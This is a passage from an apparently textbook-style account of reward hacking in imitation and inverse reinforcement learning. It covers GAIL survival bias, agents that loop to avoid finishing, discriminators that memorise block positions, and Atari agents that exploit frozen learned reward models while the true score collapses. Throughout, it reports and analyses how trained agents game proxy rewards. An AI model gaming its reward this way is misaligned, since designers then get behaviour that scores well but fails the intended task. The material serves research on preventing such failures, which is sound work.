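Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records its states and actions.
2. The program updates the discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert.
3. The program updates the policy using the reward $r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which is high wherever the discriminator mistakes the agent for the expert.

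Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the behaviour is the agent's, so their formulas look reversed. They limit how far the policy can move in one update because the estimates behind each update are noisy. This also stops the agent from optimising very far against any single version of the discriminator.

The discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

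and its best possible output is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a) + \mu_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\mu_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the agent. Suppose the expert spends 10 percent of its discounted time on some action in some state. If the agent does the same, $D^*$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If the agent raises its share to 40 percent, $D^*$ falls to 0.2 and the reward to 0.22. Overusing a good-looking state makes it worth less, as it did under the Hellinger score.

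With a perfect discriminator, the agent minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between its occupancy measure and the expert's, which is zero only when the two are equal. (Ho and Ermon's objective can also include a small bonus for varied actions.) In the toy boat race, an agent that circles shares no state-action pairs with an expert that races, so its divergence from the expert is at the maximum, $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$.

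Each occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy. An agent that reaches a divergence of zero must therefore act as the expert does in every state it visits, so gaming is impossible at this optimum. This argument holds only with a perfect discriminator, unlimited recordings and a task that never ends.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained agents as the experts. GAIL's agents almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert exactly, while *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state, never passed 60 percent. Ho and Ermon scored the agents with each task's true cost function, so an agent that had badly gamed its discriminator would have scored poorly.

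### Why looping can pay

Most real tasks end. When a robot reaches its target, for example, the episode stops and the robot receives no more reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that this is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. Since the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, zero is the lowest possible reward, and an agent that finishes the task loses the reward it could have collected by continuing.

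Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. A discriminator that has learned to separate these two paths perfectly gives the following rewards:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | $D^*$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
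| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

(Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards, which are the same values in base-10 logarithms.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

$$\text{expert: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{looping: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 \approx 2.44$$

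The agent gets a higher return by looping, even though the discriminator correctly gives the backward step zero reward. Under these rewards, an agent that never finishes would get an even higher return, about 34.8.

Retraining the discriminator hardly helps in this example. If the agent loops for ever, half of its steps still go from state 1 to state 2, as half of the expert's do, so that step keeps its reward of 0.693. The discriminator will raise the reward for the finishing step, because the agent now never takes it. But that reward would have to reach about 34.5 to match the value of looping for ever from state 2, and $-\log(1-D)$ is that large only when $D$ is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) notes that, in practice, programs cap the reward to keep training stable.

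Jena and colleagues work out when looping pays for a simplified discriminator, which gives a reward of $R$ for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the end, finishing is worth $R$. Alternating between a wrong action and a right one is worth

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

This exceeds $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. At the usual value of 0.99, looping is worth nearly 50 times as much as finishing.

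### Survival bias in experiments

This preference for keeping an episode going is called *survival bias*. Kostrikov and colleagues saw its likely effect in a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset. The arm completely failed to learn when trained with $-\log(1-D)$ and no reward for the end of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues reported task success but not how the arm spent its time, so their results don't show looping directly.

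Jena and colleagues did record the length of episodes, in five small grid worlds. With the same positive reward, their agents reached the goal in 3 percent of trials in an empty room and never completed any of the four harder tasks. The episodes always ran to the time limit. An agent that explores badly would also run out of time, but the empty room was easy to explore. Agents that received a constant penalty at every step, and no information from demonstrations, found the goal there in every trial. The positive reward must therefore have kept the others from finishing.

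On other tasks, survival bias makes imitation look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, such as falling. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step gave the same reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. The agent learned nothing from the expert, yet it scored about 1,000 points of true reward, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. It could do this because the rule for ending episodes already contains a good deal of information about the task.

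This casts some doubt on GAIL's early results, since many of the standard test tasks involve staying upright. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of settings. On tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than other rewards if the end of an episode had no reward of its own, but this advantage disappeared once the end had a learned reward. They conclude that the bias, rather than imitation of the expert, had been driving much of the learning.

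They also found that the best choice of reward differed between human demonstrations and those generated by trained agents. Apart from the Kuka experiments, most of the evidence on reward bias comes from demonstrations by trained agents, so it may not fully apply to human demonstrations.

### Ending too soon

An alternative reward is $\log D$, which is never positive. Each step lowers the agent's total reward, so the agent has an incentive to end the episode early, which is called *termination bias*. This bias suits a task that the agent should finish quickly, as long as finishing the task is the only way to end the episode.

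Suppose a goal is ten steps away and a pool of lava, which also ends the episode, is two steps away. If the agent walks to the goal exactly as the expert does, $D$ is 0.5 at each step and the return is about −6.6. If it walks into the lava and the discriminator gives each of those two steps only a 5 percent chance of being the expert's, the return is about −6.0. Training therefore favours the lava, even though the discriminator correctly classifies both steps as unlike the expert's.

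A third reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative. Jena and colleagues call it *neutral* and argue that it removes both biases, because a wrong step loses as much reward as a right step gains. In their simplified model, looping at the end returns $-R/(1+\gamma)$, which is always less than the $R$ for finishing. This result assumes that the expert's actions earn a positive reward from the start. But Kostrikov and colleagues observe that early in training the discriminator easily recognises an unskilled agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

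*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found results consistent with this. On three simulated walking and hopping robots, agents trained with the neutral reward scored almost exactly zero on a scale where the expert scores about 1, while agents trained with $-\log(1-D)$ matched the expert on all three. $-\log(1-D)$ never worked in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, but it was one of the best rewards for these robots, which have to stay upright.

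A designer who uses these rewards therefore has to know whether the agent should finish the task or keep going, and choose the formula accordingly, even though the demonstrations were supposed to supply that information.

### A reward for having finished

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution, called Discriminator-Actor-Critic or DAC, is to let the discriminator judge the end of the episode too. The program adds one number to each state, which is 0 during the episode and 1 afterwards. When an episode ends, the agent moves to a terminal state in which this number is 1 and all the others are 0, and it stays there. The program extends the expert's recordings in the same way. Reaching the end at time $T$ is then worth

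$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_{\text{end}})$$

where $r(s_{\text{end}})$ is the learned reward for the terminal state.

In the three-state example, an expert that finishes after two steps spends 98 percent of its discounted time in the terminal state. If we recompute the perfect discriminator with this time included, the agent earns about 0.70 for each step in the terminal state. Finishing directly then returns 70.0 and looping once first returns 69.0, so the agent no longer gains by looping. This also discourages ending too soon, because an agent that falls over early spends more time in the terminal state than the expert does, which lowers the reward there. The terminal state effectively turns a task that ends into one that goes on for ever, which is the kind Ho and Ermon's argument covers.

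With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. But the terminal state does not record how the episode ended. Jena and colleagues tested the method on tasks with several possible endings. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In another, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. In a third, lava lay near the route to the goal. The table gives success rates over 60 trials for each reward.

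| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door of four | Red, then blue door | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant penalty, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With four doors, DAC did about as well as an agent that opens the nearest door without looking at its colour. In a ten-step task with a discount factor of 0.99, the terminal state accounts for about 90 percent of the expert's discounted time, and an agent can match that part by opening any door. The discriminator could still penalise opening a blue door, but that penalty applies to only one step, whereas the agent keeps receiving rewards for being in the terminal state over many later steps.

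The comparison is a little unfair to DAC because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, while the original also reuses older experience. But the original uses the same terminal state, so it would also treat every ending as the same. A designer could add the colour of the opened door to the terminal state, but would first have to realise that the colour matters.

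More recent systems still need someone to specify when a task is finished. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) refines a large robot policy using a fixed reward derived from demonstrations. The refined policy reached a success rate of at least 90 percent on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. In these experiments, the learned reward guides the robot towards the expert's behaviour, but the simulator's hand-written success check determines when the task is done and moves the robot into the terminal state.

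### Memorising where the blocks were

A discriminator can also tell the agent from the expert by details that have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red cube, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. For evaluation only, they gave the arm one point for each step with the cube lifted, up to 200 per episode. In a second version, the table also held a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task.

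GAIL's discriminator told the agent and the expert apart perfectly by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. The simulator placed the blocks at random for the agent, so its episodes almost never began with one of those arrangements, and lifting the cube could not change that. If the discriminator gives every frame from the agent a 1 percent chance of being the expert's, the reward is 0.01 whether or not the arm is holding the cube, so the agent cannot learn which actions are better.

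Retraining the discriminator makes this problem worse as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's by whether the cube leaves the table. Once the agent lifts the cube too, that difference fades, so the discriminator relies more on the starting positions, and the reward that taught the agent to lift disappears.

Żołna and colleagues therefore added *early stopping* to their strongest GAIL baseline. The program restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for ten consecutive steps, which usually means the agent is succeeding. This keeps most successes out of the agent's data, so lifting the cube still distinguishes the expert from the agent. (Xu and Denil addressed the same problem by treating the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture.) Żołna and colleagues' new method, TRAIL, keeps early stopping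 and also constrains the discriminator. The table gives the best average scores in the first 12 hours of training.

| Method | Cube alone | Two extra blocks | Two extra blocks, undistorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 30 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 | 10 |

The last column shows the results without *data augmentation*, which randomly crops, rotates and recolours images so that the discriminator cannot memorise them pixel by pixel. TRAIL's constraint made a large difference only when combined with augmentation.

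Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the team drew the agent's starting positions from the demonstrations during training, so the discriminator could not use them to tell the agent from the expert. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the evaluation still used random positions. In the second, the team recorded 25 new demonstrations and kept them out of training. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, classifying a human expert as the agent. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores.

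### Why ordinary regularisation is not enough

When a classifier memorises its training data, the usual remedy is *regularisation*, which limits how complicated a function it can learn. Orsini and colleagues found that standard forms of regularisation often worked as well for discriminators as forms designed for adversarial training. But their tasks used compact measurements instead of camera images, and they were not studying memorised scenery.

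With images, general limits on the discriminator don't separate relevant from irrelevant details. The discriminator has to locate the red cube to recognise that the arm has lifted it, and a network that can locate one block can locate the other two. A limit strong enough to stop it detecting the extra blocks would probably stop it detecting the cube as well. The irrelevant feature may also be easier to learn, in which case a stricter limit would remove the useful feature first. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, a common method, which did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when the extra blocks were present.

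TRAIL instead gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. It collects two *constraining sets*, one from the expert's episodes and one from the agent's, that differ only in irrelevant details. The team used the first ten frames of each episode, because neither the expert nor the agent has started the task by then. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart, it must be using something like the block positions.

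Let $G$ be the discriminator's usual objective. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

$$G(\text{expert}, \text{agent}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on the constraining sets} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; G(\text{early expert}, \text{early agent})$$

The second term is active only when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, which is the level of guessing. It then pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever separates the expert's early frames from the agent's, so nobody has to list the irrelevant details. The same ten frames were also enough for TRAIL to learn to lift the cube when the gripper's colour was changed between the demonstrations and the agent's training.

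Frames from a robot moving at random worked about as well as early frames. Using more than 20 early frames gradually reduced performance, perhaps because the expert has started on the task in the later ones, so the constraint begins to suppress useful differences. The method also can't remove an irrelevant difference that appears only later in an episode, such as lighting that changes as the demonstrator works. Żołna and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to build suitable sets of frames for some tasks.

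### Discriminators in recent robot experiments

Two studies from late 2026 report discriminators that gave little useful guidance, though the cause is uncertain in both. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained agents for Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The GAIL agent became passive and drifted to the centre of the board. When the team varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew. It had learned that experts stay near the ball, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52.

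The discriminator may also have relied on an irrelevant difference in speed. The expert never commanded speeds above 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL agent commanded 1.0 on 99.65 percent of steps. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone, and they warn against treating the flat scores as the cause of the failure. But a discriminator that made full use of speed should have been right almost every time, and theirs was right on only 55 to 60 percent of examples.

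In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) used a discriminator to train a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The task was to put an object on a plate. In an early version, the discriminator saw both states and actions and was soon right 99.8 percent of the time. The robot succeeded in 26.2 percent of trials before training and 25.4 percent after.

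This looks like the problem that Żołna and colleagues found, but Zhu and Wang's later runs make that less certain. A revised discriminator, which received only the positions of the robot's joints, also produced no improvement at first. When Zhu and Wang kept that design but made the policy's learning rate much higher, success rose to 68.8 percent, and further training with more policy updates brought it to 76.6 percent. They didn't test the first discriminator at the higher rate, so we can't tell whether its rewards were uninformative or the policy was just learning too slowly.

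Constantly retraining the discriminator also has drawbacks. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, lists instability and shifting rewards among the weaknesses of adversarial imitation. One alternative it describes, D2-Imitation, trains a discriminator in advance and then freezes it, which makes training steadier but loses the correction that an updated discriminator provides. The survey also covers a method that, like TRAIL, keeps the adversarial training but restricts what the discriminator can use, in this case by building causal reasoning into its objective.

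### Which of these failures is reward hacking

The looping agent is hacking its reward. It gets a reward of 2.44, compared with the expert's 1.78, by putting off the task. But it does not do well on the matching objective, because looping moves its occupancy measure away from the expert's. The exploit exists because the implemented reward assigns no value to the end of an episode, and so no longer corresponds to matching. The agent that opens the nearest door under DAC is probably a milder case, since it collects most of the reward for finishing without doing the task.

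The arm that failed to lift the cube was not reward hacking, because its reward stayed low whatever it did, and it scored badly on both the proxy and the task. If any part of the system exploited its objective, it was the discriminator, which reached perfect accuracy without learning what lifting looks like. Designers can notice this failure more easily than reward hacking, because the arm's reward does not rise as it would if training were going well.

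Imitation methods that don't use adversarial training can also learn irrelevant details. One example is *ACT*, which learns the expert's actions by supervised learning and uses no reward. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which ACT succeeded 89 percent of the time with distracting objects arranged as in training, but 23 percent of the time outside those conditions. A version that learned to ignore the distractors succeeded 96 and 88 percent of the time, respectively.

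An irrelevant feature can lead to reward hacking if the agent can control it. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare a discriminator that relies on such features to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator rewarded by that classifier could end up filming scenery with no animal in it. The agent in the lifting task could not choose where the blocks started, but a robot that could push them into a memorised arrangement might earn reward for doing so.

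To prevent this, Ovinnikov and Buhmann penalise the discriminator for relying on features whose connection with expert behaviour changes between settings, such as between demonstrators. On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised GAIL's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's, although individual runs varied widely. In a simpler navigation task the results were mixed, and with some settings GAIL did best without the penalty. The returns are only indirect evidence that agents had been exploiting irrelevant features, because they don't measure which features the discriminator used.

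In one of Zhu and Wang's test episodes, the robot put the object on the plate, picked it up again and took it away. These episodes continued after a success, so the robot did not need to put off finishing the task to keep collecting reward. The discriminator received only joint positions, so it could not have distinguished a plate with the object on it from an empty one. The robot may have learned this behaviour from the expert, which got the object onto the plate in 93.8 percent of trials but had it there at the end in only 77.3 percent.

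## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial imitation trains a policy from demonstrations and then discards its discriminator. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function that the expert was pursuing. A designer could use that function to train an agent in a new environment, or with a different body, without recording new demonstrations. But the new agent would again be maximising a scalar reward, and it could exploit any mistake in the inferred function.

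### Many rewards fit one demonstration

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture based on their paper, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

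$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the policy's return from that state. The reward for $s$ itself drops out because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

A constant reward always meets this condition. If every state has reward $c$, every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the two sides are equal and every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

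In the toy boat race, the only choice is at Start. Suppose Finish pays $f$ once, while Dock pays $d$ and Lagoon pays $\ell$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a recording of an expert who races fits any reward for which $f + 9d \ge 10\ell$:

| Candidate reward | $f$ | $d$ | $\ell$ | $f + 9d$ | $10\ell$ | Fits the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's points | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | No |
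| Finished states only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Yes, as a tie |
| Smaller lagoon bonus | 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | Yes |

The recording rules out the game's points as the expert's reward, which is an advantage over training an agent on those points. But it does not rule out a reward with the smaller lagoon bonus. If a designer reuses that reward on a course where the finish is one step farther away, racing is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and circling is still worth 9.5. The new agent will circle, even though the reward explained the expert's behaviour perfectly.

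*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes another ambiguity, which comes from reward shaping. Adding bonuses of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward never changes the optimal policy, so we cannot tell from demonstrations of optimal behaviour whether the expert's reward included them. These bonuses are harmless as long as actions keep the same effects. But an inferred reward may include a bonus for an action because of where it used to lead. If turning left once led towards the exit of a maze and now leads to a dead end, the agent still receives the bonus for turning left.

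### Matching the expert's feature totals

An agent can perform as well as the expert without knowing the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. A policy's *feature totals* are the discounted sums of these features over time:

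$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The policy's return is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the weights have norm at most 1 and the agent's totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the difference in return is limited to

$$\big|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi_E)\big| \le \|w^*\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This holds for every set of weights of that size, so the designer does not have to find the right one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches such a policy by repeating three steps:

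1. The program finds the weights under which the expert beats all the agent's earlier policies by the widest margin.
2. If the margin is at most $\varepsilon$, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, it trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights and adds the policy to the list.

Each round trains an agent on a scalar reward, which the agent may exploit. But the exploiting policy then joins the list, and the next set of weights must rank the expert above it if any weights can, much as an updated judge would. At the end, the program randomly chooses one of the policies it has found at the start of each attempt, so that the average feature totals come close to the expert's.

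The guarantee can require a lot of data. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an allowed error of 1 on returns of at most 10, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 12,000 recordings for a 95 percent chance of success. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer may be enough in practice.

A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only the listed features. Suppose the true reward for driving is $0.5 \times \text{speed} - 0.5 \times \text{closeness to pedestrians}$, with both quantities between 0 and 1, but the designer lists only speed. The expert averages a speed of 0.8 and never comes close to anyone. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's return is $0.4 \times 100 = 40$. An agent that matches this speed exactly but spends 20 percent of its time right beside a pedestrian (closeness 1) has a return of 30, even though $\varepsilon$ is zero.

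Abbeel and Ng prove that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features leave out in any state, and they call this "graceful degradation". This is reassuring when the omitted reward is small, but in the driving example it can reach 0.5 per step, so the loss could be as much as 50, more than the expert's whole return.

### Choosing one reward

Different mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals, and different rewards can explain them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over routes that matches the expert's totals and has no other preferences. When actions have predictable results, a route $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ has probability

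$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. A route worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, so the model allows for occasional mistakes by the expert.

This also makes a constant reward a poor explanation. Suppose racing and circling are the only routes. A constant reward makes them equally likely, so ten recordings of races have a probability of 1 in 1,024. A reward that is 3 points higher for racing than for circling gives the same recordings a probability of about 62 percent.

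Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment using 22 features, such as road type and speed, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 trips not used for training, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that chose the fastest route. The inferred reward therefore captured something about the drivers' preferences, but nobody trained a car to maximise it, so the results don't show whether it had exploitable errors.

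Fu, Luo and Levine's method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), uses a discriminator of the same form as the VICE classifier but splits what the network learns into two parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The second part, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, can absorb shaping bonuses, which leaves $g$ as an estimate of the reward. The designer discards $h$ after training and keeps $g$. If the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic and its states are sufficiently connected, a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also relies on this result. (During training the agent receives $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can encourage it to end episodes early.)

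### Copying the expert or reusing the reward

A designer can use an inferred reward just to train an imitator, or keep it and train new agents on it. GAIL suits only the first use. Once its agent behaves exactly like the expert, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so a designer who froze it then would have a reward that doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. AIRL is designed to support both uses.

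Fu, Luo and Levine tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go around the other side. Only agents trained using AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

In a harder test, Fu, Luo and Levine learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the AIRL reward learned to turn and crawl on its two working legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied directly with GAIL scored −58.8, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward was much more useful than the copied policy, but the agent trained on it scored only about 41% as high as the one trained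 on the true reward. Fu, Luo and Levine don't report how much learned reward the agent earned during this training, so we cannot tell whether it exploited errors in that reward or just learned slowly.

Making the reward depend only on the state helps when the reward is reused, but it can make imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, this restriction reduced AIRL's score from 1,839.8 to 891.9 when the environment stayed the same.

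When a designer freezes $g$ and trains a new agent on it, $g$ is a scalar proxy like any written reward, so the hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it. Training no longer uses the expert's recordings to correct the agent if it strays from them.

### Terrain that the designer never saw

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when an agent encounters a situation that its reward's designer didn't anticipate. In the main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that works well on those terrains. The robot later encounters lava, to which her reward assigns an arbitrary value, and it may drive in.

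Their method starts from Alice's written reward instead of demonstrations, but it treats that reward as evidence about what she wants. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote and $w^*$ are the true ones, the method assumes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the design setting, and $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. She probably chose weights that led to good behaviour there. One way to approximate the calculation is to pretend that the robot has watched $\beta$ demonstrations of this behaviour and run inverse reinforcement learning on them.

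No behaviour in the design setting crosses lava, so Alice's choice contains no information about the true value of lava. Suppose that reaching the target pays 20 and every dirt cell costs 1. On a new map, the short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the long route crosses eight dirt cells. Three rewards that agree about everything in the old setting give different scores on the new map:

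| Reward for a lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 12 |
| −50 | −33 | 12 |
| +50 | 67 | 12 |
| Average of the three | 16.7 | 12 |
| Worst of the three | −33 | 12 |

If Alice's reward happens to treat lava like dirt, a robot that takes it literally chooses the short route. Being uncertain is not enough to prevent this, because a robot that considers all three rewards equally likely and maximises the average also crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from the inferred distribution:

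$$\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a route and $\phi(\xi)$ its feature totals. The long route is worth 12 under all three rewards, so the robot takes it.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to a reward can change which reward counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change how that reward ranks routes. In a preliminary comparison, the method worked best when the team measured each route against the feature totals from the design setting. With that reference point, the robot tends to reproduce those totals when it is unsure. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, planning for the worst case similarly turned a maximising objective into a matching one.

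The team tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched for every terrain in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor would score well by driving into lava, so the setup is a small model of reward hacking. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written, and in the simple versions they avoided it reliably.

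The method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target, and the planner then had no information that the cell was unfamiliar. Success classifiers could create the same problem, because a cautious planner cannot recover information that the classifier has discarded.

Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If the unknown cell were a pot of gold worth 50, the robot would still take the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask the designer in such cases. Their method assumes some weighted sum of the available features comes close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also uses a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Neither approach would help if the robot's sensors could not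 tell lava from dirt.

The theory in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's ignorance of the new setting as the normal case. It assumes that, once we know the true reward, the proxy provides no further information about the environment. Its proxies include rewards inferred from a model of someone's choices, so inferring a reward does not avoid the problem.

### Training new agents on frozen rewards

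Lavaland is a small simulation with made-up designers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence of agents hacking a reused reward. The agents first imitated human demonstrations of nine Atari games. A reward network then learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the agents trained on its output. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true game score, which the agents could not see. In some runs, the team also trained the reward network on the demonstrations by automatically ranking clips of the human player above clips the agent produced after imitation but before training on the learned reward.

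During training, the reward network kept receiving comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. The team then took the network from the best run for each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the frozen network was fully trained from the start, it did not give significantly better results in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed, so the agents were hacking the reward rather than merely failing to explore.

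Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued feedback, performance sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily, because the reward model learned from new comparisons to penalise the exploit once it became common. This is good evidence for updating the reward model during training, but it does not isolate the effect of demonstrations, since the reward was learned mainly from preferences.

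Feedback from people was often less effective than feedback from the program. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a useful direction, which created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. In effect, the annotators reintroduced the intermediate bonuses that learning from people was supposed to avoid.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, investigated why a frozen reward can fail. They used no demonstrations, only preferences that a program generated from the true reward. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, then trained 50 new agents per setting on the frozen reward. Longer training between rounds made the original agent better but the new agents worse.

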